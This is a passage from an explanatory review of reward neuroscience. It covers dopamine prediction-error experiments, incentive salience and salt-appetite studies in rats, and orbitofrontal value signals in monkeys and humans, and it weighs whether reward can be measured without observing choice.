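In TD theory, the burst at a cue is also an error, although the cue itself brings no reward. The burst could instead carry the prediction, which the brain then compares with the food. In *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) distinguished between these possibilities by inhibiting dopamine neurons at the cue.

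In a blocking experiment, a rat first learns that a tone predicts food. When a light is then added to the tone, the rat ignores the light because it already expects the food. If the dopamine burst at the tone carried that prediction, removing the burst should make the food surprising again, and the rat should learn about the light. If the burst is only an error signal, the prediction should remain without it, and the rat should still ignore the light. Maes and colleagues found that blocking still occurred when they suppressed the burst.

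The researchers also tested whether the dopamine burst at a cue causes learning. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes how they taught rats that a tone predicted food, then played the tone after a light, without food. Rats normally come to respond to the light as well, because the tone now has value and its arrival produces a prediction error. When the researchers inhibited dopamine neurons during the change from light to tone, the rats later responded less to the light. Together, the experiments support the TD account of the burst at a cue. They also show that a dopamine burst can teach an animal about an event that was never followed by food, so a burst that causes learning does not by itself indicate that a reward has just arrived.

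### Does the animal want the signal?

If stimulation acts as a prediction error, it is less obvious why rats press a lever to get it. Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, suspected that the answer depended on how fast experimenters stimulate the neurons. Natural prediction errors usually involve 10 to 20 spikes a second, while self-stimulation experiments often use 50 pulses a second or more.

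The team let six rats press one lever for sugar pellets and another for dopamine stimulation at 20 pulses a second. The rats pressed for stimulation when every press produced it. When they had to press an average of five and then ten times, they kept working for pellets but not for stimulation. Five other rats, which received 50 pulses a second, worked hard for both.

Millard and colleagues had also taught the rats that one sound predicted pellets and another predicted stimulation. In a test where neither lever produced anything, the pellet sound made both groups press the pellet lever, but the stimulation sound made only the 50-pulse group press the stimulation lever. The 50-pulse group seemed to treat stimulation as a particular outcome, much as they treated sugar.

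But in a blocking experiment with nine more rats, stimulation at 20 pulses a second still made them learn about a cue they would normally have ignored. They associated the cue with the specific food that followed. When the researchers later made some of the rats ill after they ate that food, those rats spent less time in the food port during the cue.

The two rates produced about the same number of spikes, but the faster one packed them into a shorter time and released more dopamine. Millard and colleagues conclude that a burst of natural strength produces learning without being a reward in itself, while the faster stimulation creates an artificial event that animals will work for. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that the weaker stimulation had some value but less than a pellet, since it released less dopamine than food did. *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine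 Neurons by Natural Reward* reports that bursts resembling the response to a natural reinforcer are enough to reinforce an action. This finding agrees with how Millard's rats behaved when each press earned stimulation, but it does not show how hard an animal would work for such a burst.

*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that animals work for the stimulation itself. Mice turned a wheel left or right. One direction led to a tone on 70% of trials and the other on 10%, and the better direction changed from time to time. After the tone, a mouse could lick a dry spout to receive one second of dopamine stimulation at 20 pulses a second.

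Sometimes the mice heard the tone but did not lick, so they received no stimulation. They were as likely to repeat a turn after these trials as after trials with stimulation. In a separate group, stimulation began automatically with the tone. When the team removed the tone, these mice performed much worse, although they still received the stimulation. Apparently, the stimulation had made the tone valuable, and the mice were working for the tone.

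This is what we would expect from an error signal that raises the value of whatever precedes it. But other experiments suggest that the error may not be about value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues. The rats associated the cues with the events that followed, whether or not those events had value, but the cues themselves did not become valuable. Blocking experiments can therefore show that dopamine works as a teaching signal without showing that it teaches the animal about reward.

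### Errors that never go away

One difficulty with a fixed error is that the tone's value in the table's last row would rise on every trial, without limit. If each lever press produces the same error, even weak stimulation should eventually make a rat work as fast as it can.

Shizgal and colleagues looked for this acceleration by offering rats stimulation at different strengths. The rats worked faster for stronger stimulation, but at intermediate strengths they kept a fairly steady, intermediate pace instead of speeding up to their maximum. The team obtained stable behaviour of this kind from 26 rats working for electrical stimulation and 9 working for optical stimulation.

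If electrical stimulation acts as a reward, the rat can learn to expect it, so the electrical results need not be a problem. But dopamine release should then fade as the rat's prediction improves. Shizgal and colleagues found that the release continued throughout, though they measured dopamine and behaviour together in only two rats. Optical stimulation is harder to explain this way because it acts directly on the dopamine neurons.

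The neuroscientist Peter Dayan, one of the originators of the dopamine theory, suggested a solution. Predictions might lower the activity of dopamine neurons that the light does not reach, offsetting the extra activity in the neurons it does reach. If they offset it completely, stimulation would be equivalent to a reward, as in the equation (r − V) + 1 = (r + 1) − V. Shizgal and colleagues doubt that predictions can lower activity enough, because dopamine neurons fire only 3 to 5 times a second at rest, so several might have to fall silent to compensate for each stimulated neuron. Complete compensation would also restore blocking, but Usypchuk and colleagues did not see blocking.

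Forgetting could explain both results. Suppose an action loses 10% of its value between trials and each stimulation adds 0.5. Its value will settle at 5, where the loss equals the gain. If each stimulation adds only 0.25, the value will settle at 2.5. Rats would then work at a steady pace that depends on the strength of stimulation, and would still learn about an added cue. Steady behaviour therefore does not rule out an error signal, although none of these experiments tested this explanation. Shizgal and colleagues make their prediction only for a brain in which nothing opposes the effect of the repeated errors.

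In *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026) followed the signal over much longer training. Mice pressed one lever for a drop of fat solution and another for stimulation that produced a short series of dopamine bursts. Each lever had its own cue, and a sensor measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. As 38 mice learned the task, both cues began to evoke a dopamine response. The response to the delivery of fat disappeared, but the response to stimulation persisted. Cocaine also kept raising dopamine after delivery in trained mice.

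A leading theory of addiction starts from this difference. Because a drug raises dopamine no matter how well the animal predicts it, each dose should add to the value of the cues that precede it. To test this, Pascoli and colleagues gave 29 mice more than 500 extra trials over about a month. The dopamine response to the stimulation cue did not grow, and the mice's preference did not shift towards stimulation. But when the team gave other mice 30 bursts per delivery instead of 2, the response to the cue rose and about half of the mice switched to preferring stimulation. These results are what we would expect if the cue's value settles at a level set by the strength of stimulation, rather than rising with every prediction error.

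The team also compared preference with dopamine recorded in trials that offered only one lever. In separate trials, 68 mice chose between the two levers, and 27 preferred fat, 13 preferred stimulation and 28 had no clear preference. Mice with a larger response to the fat cue than to the stimulation cue tended to choose fat, with a correlation of 0.55. For dopamine after delivery, the correlation was −0.18 and not statistically significant. The results were similar in 49 mice that chose between fat and cocaine, where the correlation at the cue was 0.60.

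Dopamine at delivery was a misleading measure of reward in these data. In trained mice, stimulation produced far more dopamine at delivery than fat did, but twice as many mice preferred fat. The response to the cue was a better guide, because it reflected what the mouse had learned to predict. The recordings involved no choice between levers, so they meet the weakest standard of independence, but the researchers needed the choice trials to learn which part of the dopamine signal to use.

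### Replacing water with dopamine

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, removed the natural reinforcer. Mice smelled one odour that usually came before stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, and another that was followed by nothing. The team set the strength of stimulation for each mouse so that the stimulation released about as much dopamine as a drop of water did.

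Over days of training, the five mice with the light-sensitive protein developed the classic pattern of a TD error. Dopamine rose at the paired odour and dipped when the expected stimulation did not come, though these changes were only about 5% of the response to unexpected water. Stimulation also produced a smaller response when the odour had predicted it, so the brain can cancel at least part of an artificial burst. Three control mice without the protein did not develop the pattern.

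The researchers traced the change to D1 neurons, striatal neurons that carry one kind of dopamine receptor. Stimulation gradually strengthened their response to the paired odour, but they did not respond to the dopamine itself. A value signal should behave this way, because it predicts an outcome without responding to it.

Next, the team tested how D1 activity affects dopamine neurons by switching on D1 neurons in various patterns in untrained mice. Suppose D1 activity represents value, and it jumps from 0 to 1, stays there briefly and returns to 0. With γ at 0.9 and no reward, the TD error is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 at the start, 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 while the activity lasts, and 0 − 1 = −1 at the end. Dopamine followed the same course, with a burst, then a level slightly below normal, and then a dip. It also followed the predicted pattern when the researchers raised or lowered D1 activity gradually.

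So D1 neurons and dopamine neurons can form a learning loop. Dopamine strengthens the D1 neurons' response to a cue, and the circuit between the two cell types turns changes in that response into prediction errors. D1 neurons are inhibitory, but switching them on made dopamine neurons fire within a tenth of a second, so other cells are probably involved.

Campbell and colleagues also tested whether the nucleus accumbens contributes when mice learn about real water, by injecting a drug that temporarily silences neurons there. The drug reduced the dopamine response to an odour that predicted water. It sharply increased the response to the predicted water, but not to unpredicted water. This is what should happen if the drug removes the prediction and leaves the response to water intact.

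The experiment is strong evidence that the brain contains machinery for computing TD errors, but weaker evidence about where reward comes from. When the team stimulated D1 neurons, the loop calculated γV(next) − V(now), which is the TD error without its reward term. When they stimulated dopamine fibres, they bypassed whatever normally assigns value to a drop of water. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw similarly says it is still unclear how the brain determines the value of a reinforcer. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the rival theory ANCCR, told Mesa that the results do not completely rule it out.

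### Can neurons replace behaviour as the test of learning?

The behavioural evidence in Campbell and colleagues' experiment was slight. After training, mice made more anticipatory facial movements in response to the paired odour than to the other one. Kauê Costa, who worked on the experiments with neutral cues, told Mesa that the case would be stronger if the team showed that stimulation changed what mice choose.

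The lack of a choice test is a fair criticism of a claim about the minimal circuit for learning, but it is an advantage for measuring reward without choice. Dopamine neurons and D1 neurons changed their responses even in mice whose movements after the odour did not detectably change. In principle, an experimenter could present a new odour before some other event, such as water infused into the stomach, and see whether the D1 response to the odour grows. The animal would not have to do anything, so each measurement would meet the strictest standard of independence.

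It is hard to know whether a growing D1 response means that the event was good. Campbell and colleagues could recognise a value signal partly because they knew what happens when thirsty mice learn about water. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum also strengthens what comes before it, but regardless of the outcome. Researchers eventually have to show that the neural change makes animals seek the event that the odour predicts.

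Some evidence of such a link comes from monkeys. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which one picture came before juice and another came before juice with added dopamine stimulation. The monkeys' dopamine neurons began to respond more strongly to the second picture, and over 20 to 25 repetitions the animals also came to prefer it. If further experiments confirmed that the neural response and the preference develop together, researchers could use behaviour to validate the neural measure, then apply that measure to new events without testing behaviour each time.

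Even a validated measure would not fully separate reward from innate value, because either could strengthen the same D1 neurons. To tell them apart, experimenters would have to intervene earlier in the circuit, where the brain first scores the taste or its effects on the body.

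## Pleasure reactions and "wanting": reward measured without choice

The brain has to score a taste before it can compute a prediction error about it, and an animal's facial reaction might reflect that score. Researchers measure these reactions with the taste-reactivity test. They run a little fluid into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube, film its face, and classify its reactions in slow motion. Tongue protrusions and paw licks count as positive, while gapes, headshakes and flailing paws count as negative. The rat gets the same fluid however it reacts.

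In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) treat the positive reactions as a sign of "liking", the pleasure of a taste at the moment of tasting. They distinguish this from "wanting", the motivation to pursue something, and hold that neither has to be conscious. They count choices and lever presses as measures of "wanting".

### Rats that starve beside food

Berridge and Robinson used the test to check the theory that dopamine produces pleasure. They injected rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons, which removed up to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the upper striatum. Rats with such extensive damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they typically stop eating and drinking, and they starve unless someone feeds them artificially, even when food is within reach. If we judged only by what these rats seek, we would conclude that food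 had lost its value to them.

In the taste-reactivity test, however, the rats reacted positively to sugar and negatively to quinine, as normal rats do. They also learned normally to react with disgust to a once pleasant taste after the experimenters changed what it predicted. Diazepam, a sedative that makes tastes more pleasant to rats, increased their positive reactions by the usual amount. Berridge and Robinson conclude that animals need dopamine for "wanting" but not for "liking" or for learning new likes and dislikes. Berridge told the podcast Hear This Idea (2020) that he started his career convinced that dopamine was pleasure and found it painful to get results that did not fit.

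Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026), in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, describe similar evidence from mice with a genetic change that prevents them from making dopamine. Without a daily drug that restores dopamine, these mice starve even when surrounded by palatable food, although they readily climb the walls of their cages. When researchers help them to eat, the mice still choose sugar over less palatable options. So even behavioural measures can give different results, because an animal may choose one food over another when it will not approach either by itself.

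"Liking" seems to depend more on opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals, acting in small regions called hedonic hotspots. In 2005, Susana Peciña and Berridge injected a drug that activates opioid receptors at many sites in the medial shell, the inner part of the nucleus accumbens. In one region of about a cubic millimetre, the drug increased rats' positive reactions to sugar. Injections anywhere in the medial shell made the rats eat more, but at most sites they showed no sign of enjoying the taste more. Measuring only how much they ate would therefore not have distinguished the hotspot from the tissue around it.

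### How hunger or thirst could change a cue's pull

"Wanting", technically called incentive salience, makes a cue or a food attractive, so that it grabs the animal's attention and the animal approaches it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to two psychologists. In the 1970s, Dalbir Bindra proposed that a cue for food takes on some of the food's own attraction. In the 1980s, Frederick Toates added that this attraction depends on the animal's current state, just as food tastes better to a hungry animal.

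Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this into an equation:

Ṽ(s_t) = r̃(r_t, κ) + γV(s_{t+1})

Here s_t is the situation at time t, when the animal meets the cue, and Ṽ(s_t) is the cue's incentive salience. The reward the animal has learned to associate with the cue is r_t. V(s_{t+1}) is the learned value of the next situation, and γ is the discount factor. The new term is κ (kappa), a positive number that represents the current state of the body and brain. It is 1 if the state is the same as during learning, above 1 if an appetite has grown and below 1 if the animal is sated. The function r̃ combines r_t with κ.

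Zhang and colleagues propose two versions of this rule, one multiplicative (κ × r_t) and one additive (r_t + log κ). When κ is 1, both leave r_t unchanged and the equation gives the ordinary learned value. The table shows the results for a cue for something unpleasant, with r_t at −1.3, the figure in their simulations. It uses natural logarithms and assumes that nothing of value comes afterwards.

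| κ | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −2.6 | −0.61 |
| 5 | −6.5 | 0.31 |

Multiplying by a larger κ only makes a repulsive cue more repulsive, whereas adding can make it attractive. A negative κ would also make the cue attractive, but it would reverse the ranking, so of three salt solutions, the one the animal found most disgusting would become its favourite. Addition raises or lowers all the values together and keeps their ranking.

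κ is specific to one kind of outcome, so a need for salt raises it for salt cues and not for sugar cues. It also acts at once. The animal does not have to taste anything in its new state, and its stored values stay as they were.

Zhang and colleagues tested the multiplying version in rats that had learned that two cues in sequence preceded sugar. Suppose the sugar has a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. The early cue then has a value of 0.9 and the later cue 1. If a drug doubles κ, the later cue's value rises to 2 and the early cue's stays at 0.9, because κ acts only on the reward that comes next. A TD error should be largest at the early cue, and a pleasure signal at the sugar. The team recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the nucleus accumbens' output. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine, shifted the neurons' firing towards the later cue. A history of repeated amphetamine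 doses did the same, and the two effects added up.

### A cue for disgusting salt

A striking test of the theory used salt, because laboratory rats have never been short of it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers that came out of the walls. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson of the 1998 paper.) One lever always appeared before an infusion into the mouth of water about three times as salty as the sea. Another appeared before sugar solution, and nothing followed the third. The rats did not have to press any of the levers.

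The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings of levers with fluids, the experimenters injected two drugs that imitate the body's signals of salt shortage. The next day, they presented the levers again without fluid.

The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they continued to ignore the lever that predicted nothing. Over 80% of the rats also made positive facial reactions to the salt lever, although that much salt had always disgusted them.

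Later that day, the experimenters ran the salty water into the rats' mouths again. Positive reactions were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, and negative reactions fell by more than half. After the rats regained their normal salt balance, the lever became partly repulsive again, even though they had not tasted the salty water since the test.

Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a lever can be attractive. But that cannot explain why the rats were drawn to the salt lever rather than the control lever. In other rats, they measured Fos, a protein that builds up in neurons after strong activity. The salt lever and the salt shortage together raised Fos several-fold in the VTA, while the shortage alone had no significant effect there.

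Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier recording experiment that also removed approach behaviour by using tones as cues, which a rat cannot approach or nibble. In normal rats, neurons in the ventral pallidum fired strongly to the tone for sugar but not to the tone for salt. When the rats were short of salt, the neurons fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone, again before the rats had tasted salt in that state. This comes close to the strictest standard of independence, since the rats did not have to do anything. But a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, so the researchers could not tell whether the increase in firing represented a change from bad to good or only from unimportant to important.

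### Can learned values explain the change?

A simple TD learner stores one number for each cue and changes it only after a prediction error. The number for the salt lever was negative, and nothing had happened since the injections to change it, so the learner should have avoided the lever on the first test. The number might have risen gradually after rewarding tastes of the salt. Someone who had inferred the rats' reward function from all their behaviour during training would also have wrongly predicted that the rats would avoid the lever.

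*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) proposes that the rats used model-based learning. A model-based learner remembers that a cue leads to an outcome, in this case a salty taste, and works out how good that outcome would be now. The reward function then has two inputs, the outcome and the state of the body. It might give strong salt −1 in a normal rat and +1 in a rat that needs salt.

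This explains why only the salt lever became attractive, but not where the positive number came from. The rats remembered strong salt only as disgusting, so experience could not have supplied it. Some part of the brain must have been able to supply it before the rats had ever needed salt. That part need not be sophisticated. Dayan and Berridge cite evidence that rats without a cortex can still revalue what they have learned when they become short of salt.

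Dayan and Berridge also point out a weakness in the κ model, which describes how much a cue's pull changes but not how the brain changes it. To apply the right κ, the brain has to know that this lever means salt and that one means sugar, and a stored value doesn't include that information. No one has measured κ directly, so researchers choose a value large enough to fit what the rats did, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure reward without behaviour.

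A learner could also rely on stored values if it kept several for each cue. In *Reward Bases*, a model from 2024, the brain learns a separate value for each type of reinforcer and weights them by current need. This explains why the dopamine response to a cue can fall on the first trial after an animal has lost interest in one type of food. The same approach might explain the salt result if the weight for salt could change from negative to positive. So the experiment rules out theories that store a single value per cue, but not every theory based on stored values.

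Dopamine neurons' response to the taste of salt itself depends on whether the body needs salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that activity in rats' VTA dopamine neurons fell below its resting level when the rats tasted salty water. After salt depletion, the same taste produced peaks larger than those previously recorded for sugar. The rats also licked much more vigorously, so the recordings alone cannot rule out that movement affected the neurons' activity.

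Tests that require an animal to act can miss a change in value, because the animal may fail to work for something it now values. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which salt-depleted rats failed to perform actions that had earned salt until they had tasted salt while depleted. In other experiments, rats did press more on a lever distinctively paired with salt. One explanation for the failures is that an unfamiliar need makes the model-based prediction uncertain, so the rats rely on habit.

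### Rats that approach the cue and rats that approach the food

In 2011, Shelly Flagel and colleagues found that two rats can learn the same thing about a cue but have very different dopamine responses to it. In their task, a lever came out for a few seconds and then food dropped into a cup, whatever the rat did. Some rats, called sign-trackers, went to the lever and nibbled it, while others, called goal-trackers, went to the cup and waited. According to Heck and colleagues, both types learned equally well that the lever predicted food.

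In sign-trackers, dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens moved from the food to the lever over training, as the TD theory predicts. In goal-trackers, dopamine continued to rise when the food arrived, and the lever produced little or no response. Drugs that block dopamine receptors prevented rats from learning to approach the lever but not from learning to approach the cup.

If dopamine carried the only prediction error, the goal-trackers should have had the same pattern, because they too had learned to predict the food. Supporters of incentive salience conclude that dopamine makes the lever attractive. One of the original team helped to develop another possible explanation. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues, 2014) explains the two types of rat with a mixture of two learning systems. On this kind of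 account, sign-trackers depend mainly on stored values trained by dopamine, and goal-trackers depend mainly on a model of which events follow which.

That account does not fit easily with the salt experiment. If sign-tracking came from stored values, sign-trackers should have continued to avoid the salt lever. But Robinson and Berridge had screened most of their rats for sign-tracking beforehand, and both types were drawn to the salt lever equally. Sign-trackers do fit the account in other tests. For example, they keep approaching a lever after its food has become less palatable. Dayan and Berridge suggest that a bodily need may change a cue's pull more directly than a new association does, but this remains a conjecture.

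Approaching the lever or the cup doesn't count as a choice here, because the food arrives either way. But a rat's dopamine response to the lever is not a reliable measure of how much it values food, since by that measure goal-trackers would seem to expect almost none.

### Does dopamine teach, or does it also drive behaviour?

*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* argues that dopamine bursts of natural size mainly affect what an animal does later, through learning, and have only a small effect on what it is doing now. According to the review, many experiments exaggerated the immediate effect by releasing too much dopamine. Coddington and Dudman found that dopamine stimulation made mice move only when it was about five times as strong as the response to a natural reinforcer. At natural strength, mice still learned to prefer the place where they received it.

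In another experiment, researchers inhibited dopamine neurons before or just after mice received a reinforcer. Inhibiting them afterwards greatly reduced the mice's anticipatory licking. Inhibiting them beforehand, when the mice would normally start to lick, had a modest effect in one cluster of dopamine neurons and no significant effect in the VTA. Silencing part of the motor cortex instead produced the reverse pattern.

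Hennig and colleagues argue that the immediate effect is real. They reanalysed the recordings from Qian and colleagues' 14 mice, using only the smell that predicted water equally well throughout. Even on the last day of training, mice licked more on trials in which the smell had produced more dopamine, with an average correlation of 0.33. Licking also increased just after spontaneous peaks of dopamine between trials. This increase appeared in most phases of the experiment, but not in the one where a second smell signalled the extra water.

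Correlations of this kind could arise because arousal raises both dopamine and licking, or because of noise in how the mouse perceives the smell. The best evidence therefore comes from an experiment in which researchers inhibited dopamine neurons during the cue on a random half of trials. Mice licked less on those trials. In simulations, a learner whose licking depended only on value did not show this difference, because the trials were randomly mixed and it learned the same value for both kinds.

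The review accepts that dopamine has some immediate effect, and Hennig and colleagues accept that it drives learning, so they disagree mainly about how much the immediate effect matters. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in licking. On current evidence, driving learning seems to be the larger role of dopamine bursts of ordinary size.

Even a modest immediate effect matters for measurement, because many experimenters use anticipatory licking as a choice-free sign of how much reward an animal expects. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, giving water without a cue reduced licking to a smell that still predicted as much water as before. If licking partly follows the prediction error at the cue, it does not measure value alone.

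This dispute also affects how to interpret the results from the starving rats. The toxin removed nearly all their dopamine for days, including the steady background level, so the experiment cannot show that short bursts produce "wanting" from moment to moment. The rats may have stopped seeking food because of slower changes in the striatum. But they learned new disgust reactions normally, so dopamine cannot be necessary for every kind of learning about good and bad tastes.

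### What does a facial reaction measure?

These reactions may be only reflexes, as a sceptic might argue, but if so, the rest of the brain adjusts them according to how good the taste is for the animal at the time. In 1978, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren found that rats still reacted to sugar and quinine after surgery had separated the brainstem from the rest of the brain, so the brainstem can produce these movements by itself. But in an intact rat, the reaction depends on more than the taste. The same salty water produced gapes one day and paw licks two days later. Learning, diazepam and opioids in a hotspot also change the reaction.

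It is harder to establish whether the rat feels pleasure, because rats can't report their feelings. Human infants make similar faces, though, and Berridge and Robinson report that people still say they feel pleasure after taking drugs that block dopamine. This agrees with the results from dopamine-depleted rats. Pleasure is therefore a reasonable interpretation of the rat's reactions.

The reaction might also reflect reward in the algorithmic sense. If so, it should stay strong when the animal fully expects the taste, whereas a prediction error should fade. In the salt experiment, a lever signaled every infusion of sugar, and the rats still reacted positively to the sugar after training. In this respect, their reactions behaved like reward (r) rather than prediction error (δ). The match is imperfect because salt-depleted rats also reacted to the salt lever before any salt arrived, when r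 should have been zero. These reactions were about a sixth as frequent as those to the salt itself, so the measure seems to include a little anticipation.

A facial reaction can also be classed as positive or negative, which the dopamine recordings and the axioms could not establish. We can make this classification without watching animals choose, because tongue movements help take fluid in and gapes help expel it.

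The evidence does not show that the process behind the reaction drives learning, but the blocking test from the previous section could help test this. An experimenter could teach a rat that a tone predicts sugar, then add a light and inject an opioid into the hotspot, so that the same sugar produces a stronger positive reaction. If the opioid has raised the reward, the sugar should now be better than predicted and the rat should learn about the light. Injections just outside the hotspot, which increase eating but not positive reactions, would be a control.

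Even if this worked, it would cover only things an animal tastes, not water infused into the stomach, warmth, safety or company.

### One goal or several systems?

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls has a simpler theory, in which "wanting" and "liking" do not need separate explanations. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he argues that genes specify a set of goals, perhaps about 100, such as a sweet taste or the absence of pain. Motivation is the state of an animal working towards one of these goals, and emotion is the state that follows when it gets the goal or fails to. A hungry rat seeks sugar and enjoys it because the same genes and brain systems make sugar a goal.

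Rolls also doubts that automatic responses reveal much about emotion. A bell that makes a dog salivate could be linked directly to salivation, with no representation of a goal in between, and the same could be true of a lever that a rat nibbles. Rolls prefers evidence from actions that an animal performs to get a particular outcome and stops performing when it no longer needs that outcome. But this brings back the original difficulty, because Rolls defines a reward as anything for which an animal will work.

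The theory explains well why "wanting" and "liking" usually agree. It explains less well why rats without dopamine stop seeking food but still react to sugar as if they enjoyed it. It is plausible that the goal is the same and the damage affects only the route from the goal to action, but this explanation requires the brain to have separate routes, which is much of what Berridge and Robinson claim.

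If the routes are separate, researchers cannot judge every other measure against choice. Zhang and colleagues identify incentive salience with what economists call decision utility, the weight an option carries when someone chooses. They argue that it can rise without any change in how a person remembers, predicts or enjoys an outcome. Someone with an addiction may then pursue a drug without expecting to enjoy it much. That person's choices would reveal a preference, but they would be poor evidence of pleasure or of the reward that future learning depends on, so a facial reaction that conflicts with them is not necessarily wrong.

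"Wanting" is also a poor candidate for the reward signal itself. In the κ model, it results when the brain adjusts a learned reward to suit the animal's current needs, and it can change without anything new to learn from. Dopamine bursts are closer to an error than to a reward. The remaining candidate is the process that evaluates an outcome before the other systems use the result. The salt experiments give some evidence for such a process. A shortage of salt changed the facial reaction to salt, the pull of its cue and the response of dopamine neurons to its taste, all in the same direction. It is simpler to suppose that these three systems share an earlier evaluation of salt than that each detects the shortage in its own way.

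## Human and monkey value signals: reading preference outside choice

Choosing between a drink and a snack means comparing things that have little in common. Neuroeconomists, who study how the brain makes such decisions, often assume that it first places every option on a single scale of value. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) calls this a central axiom of economic models of choice, and adds that in economics the value of each option has to be inferred from an agent's actions. But if the brain has such a scale, researchers might be able to read values on it when nobody is choosing.

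In this field, "value" means how much an item is worth to the chooser. In reinforcement-learning terms, this is closer to reward than to value, so "economic value" is a clearer name.

### Value cells in the orbitofrontal cortex

The best-known evidence from single neurons comes from a 2006 study in which Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. As *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) explains, experimenters in this series of studies inferred the juices' relative values from the monkeys' choices and used those values to interpret the neurons' activity.

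Suppose a monkey is as likely to choose one drop of grape juice as three drops of apple juice. If we count a drop of apple juice as 1, a drop of grape juice is worth 3.

| Offer | Value of the apple juice offered | Juice chosen | Value of the juice chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | 2 | Grape | 3 |
| 1 grape or 4 apple | 4 | Apple | 4 |
| 2 grape or 4 apple | 4 | Grape | 6 |

A different group of neurons tracked each of the three quantities in the table. A neuron that tracks the value of the apple juice should fire equally in the last two rows, although the monkey takes the apple juice in one and refuses it in the other. Such neurons therefore don't simply reflect the decision, but in this example they might encode only the number of drops. Neurons that track the value of the chosen juice are better evidence of a common scale, because they respond to one drop of grape juice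 as they do to three drops of apple juice. But we know this is the right exchange rate only from the monkey's choices.

Some evidence does not involve choice. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes orbitofrontal neurons that responded to a smell associated with a juice, and responded less once the animal had drunk its fill of that juice. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) questions whether there is a common scale of value, but lists many brain-imaging studies that seem to support one. In these studies, activity in the striatum and in a region that includes the orbitofrontal cortex varied with how much people valued money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes.

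In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), Ballesta and colleagues passed electric current into monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex. A weak current shifted the monkeys' choices in a predictable direction, as if it had raised the value of particular offers. A stronger current made their choices more erratic.

Results in rodents conflict. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted choices in the 2020 mouse study, but *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) found no such effect in rats. Even in monkeys, the stimulation experiments show only that these neurons help the animal choose. A reward signal also has to score outcomes and drive learning from them, which these experiments did not test.

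### The case against stored values

Hayden and Niv (2021, *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*) accept that many neurons fire in proportion to economic value, but doubt that the brain normally computes it. They point out that people can choose without computing it. For example, someone looking for a flat might compare the rents, and the sizes only if the rents are similar. Rules like this can lead to circular choices, as in Dean's example of the Jaffa Cake, the Kit Kat and the crisps.

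An animal can also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In an actor-critic model, one part, the critic, predicts the total future reward from each state and calculates prediction errors. The other part, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat actions that were followed by positive errors. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor might learn to press only the third lever, with final weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. We could not tell from these weights that the fourth lever is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

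Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people seemed to learn this way. Participants learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two other options brought punishment less often. When they later chose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair, they tended to choose the second, although it sometimes brought punishment and the first sometimes won. This makes sense if they had learned to pick one member of each pair and avoid the other, but not if they had learned what each option was worth.

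This is a good argument against assuming that every choice depends on stored economic values, but not against reward signals, because the critic needs reward as an input to calculate prediction errors. An animal could have a reward signal without any neurons that store the value of apple juice.

Hayden and Niv also argue that the recordings have other explanations. Some orbitofrontal neurons fire more for better options, some fire less, and most show no relationship with value. If a neuron responds differently to each of three juices for reasons unrelated to value, its responses can fall in six possible orders. One matches the monkey's ranking and another reverses it, so a third of such neurons would seem to encode value. This objection is weaker when experimenters also vary the amount of each juice, as Padoa-Schioppa and Assad did. But attention, arousal and movement vigour also tend to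 increase with the value of an offer, and are harder to rule out.

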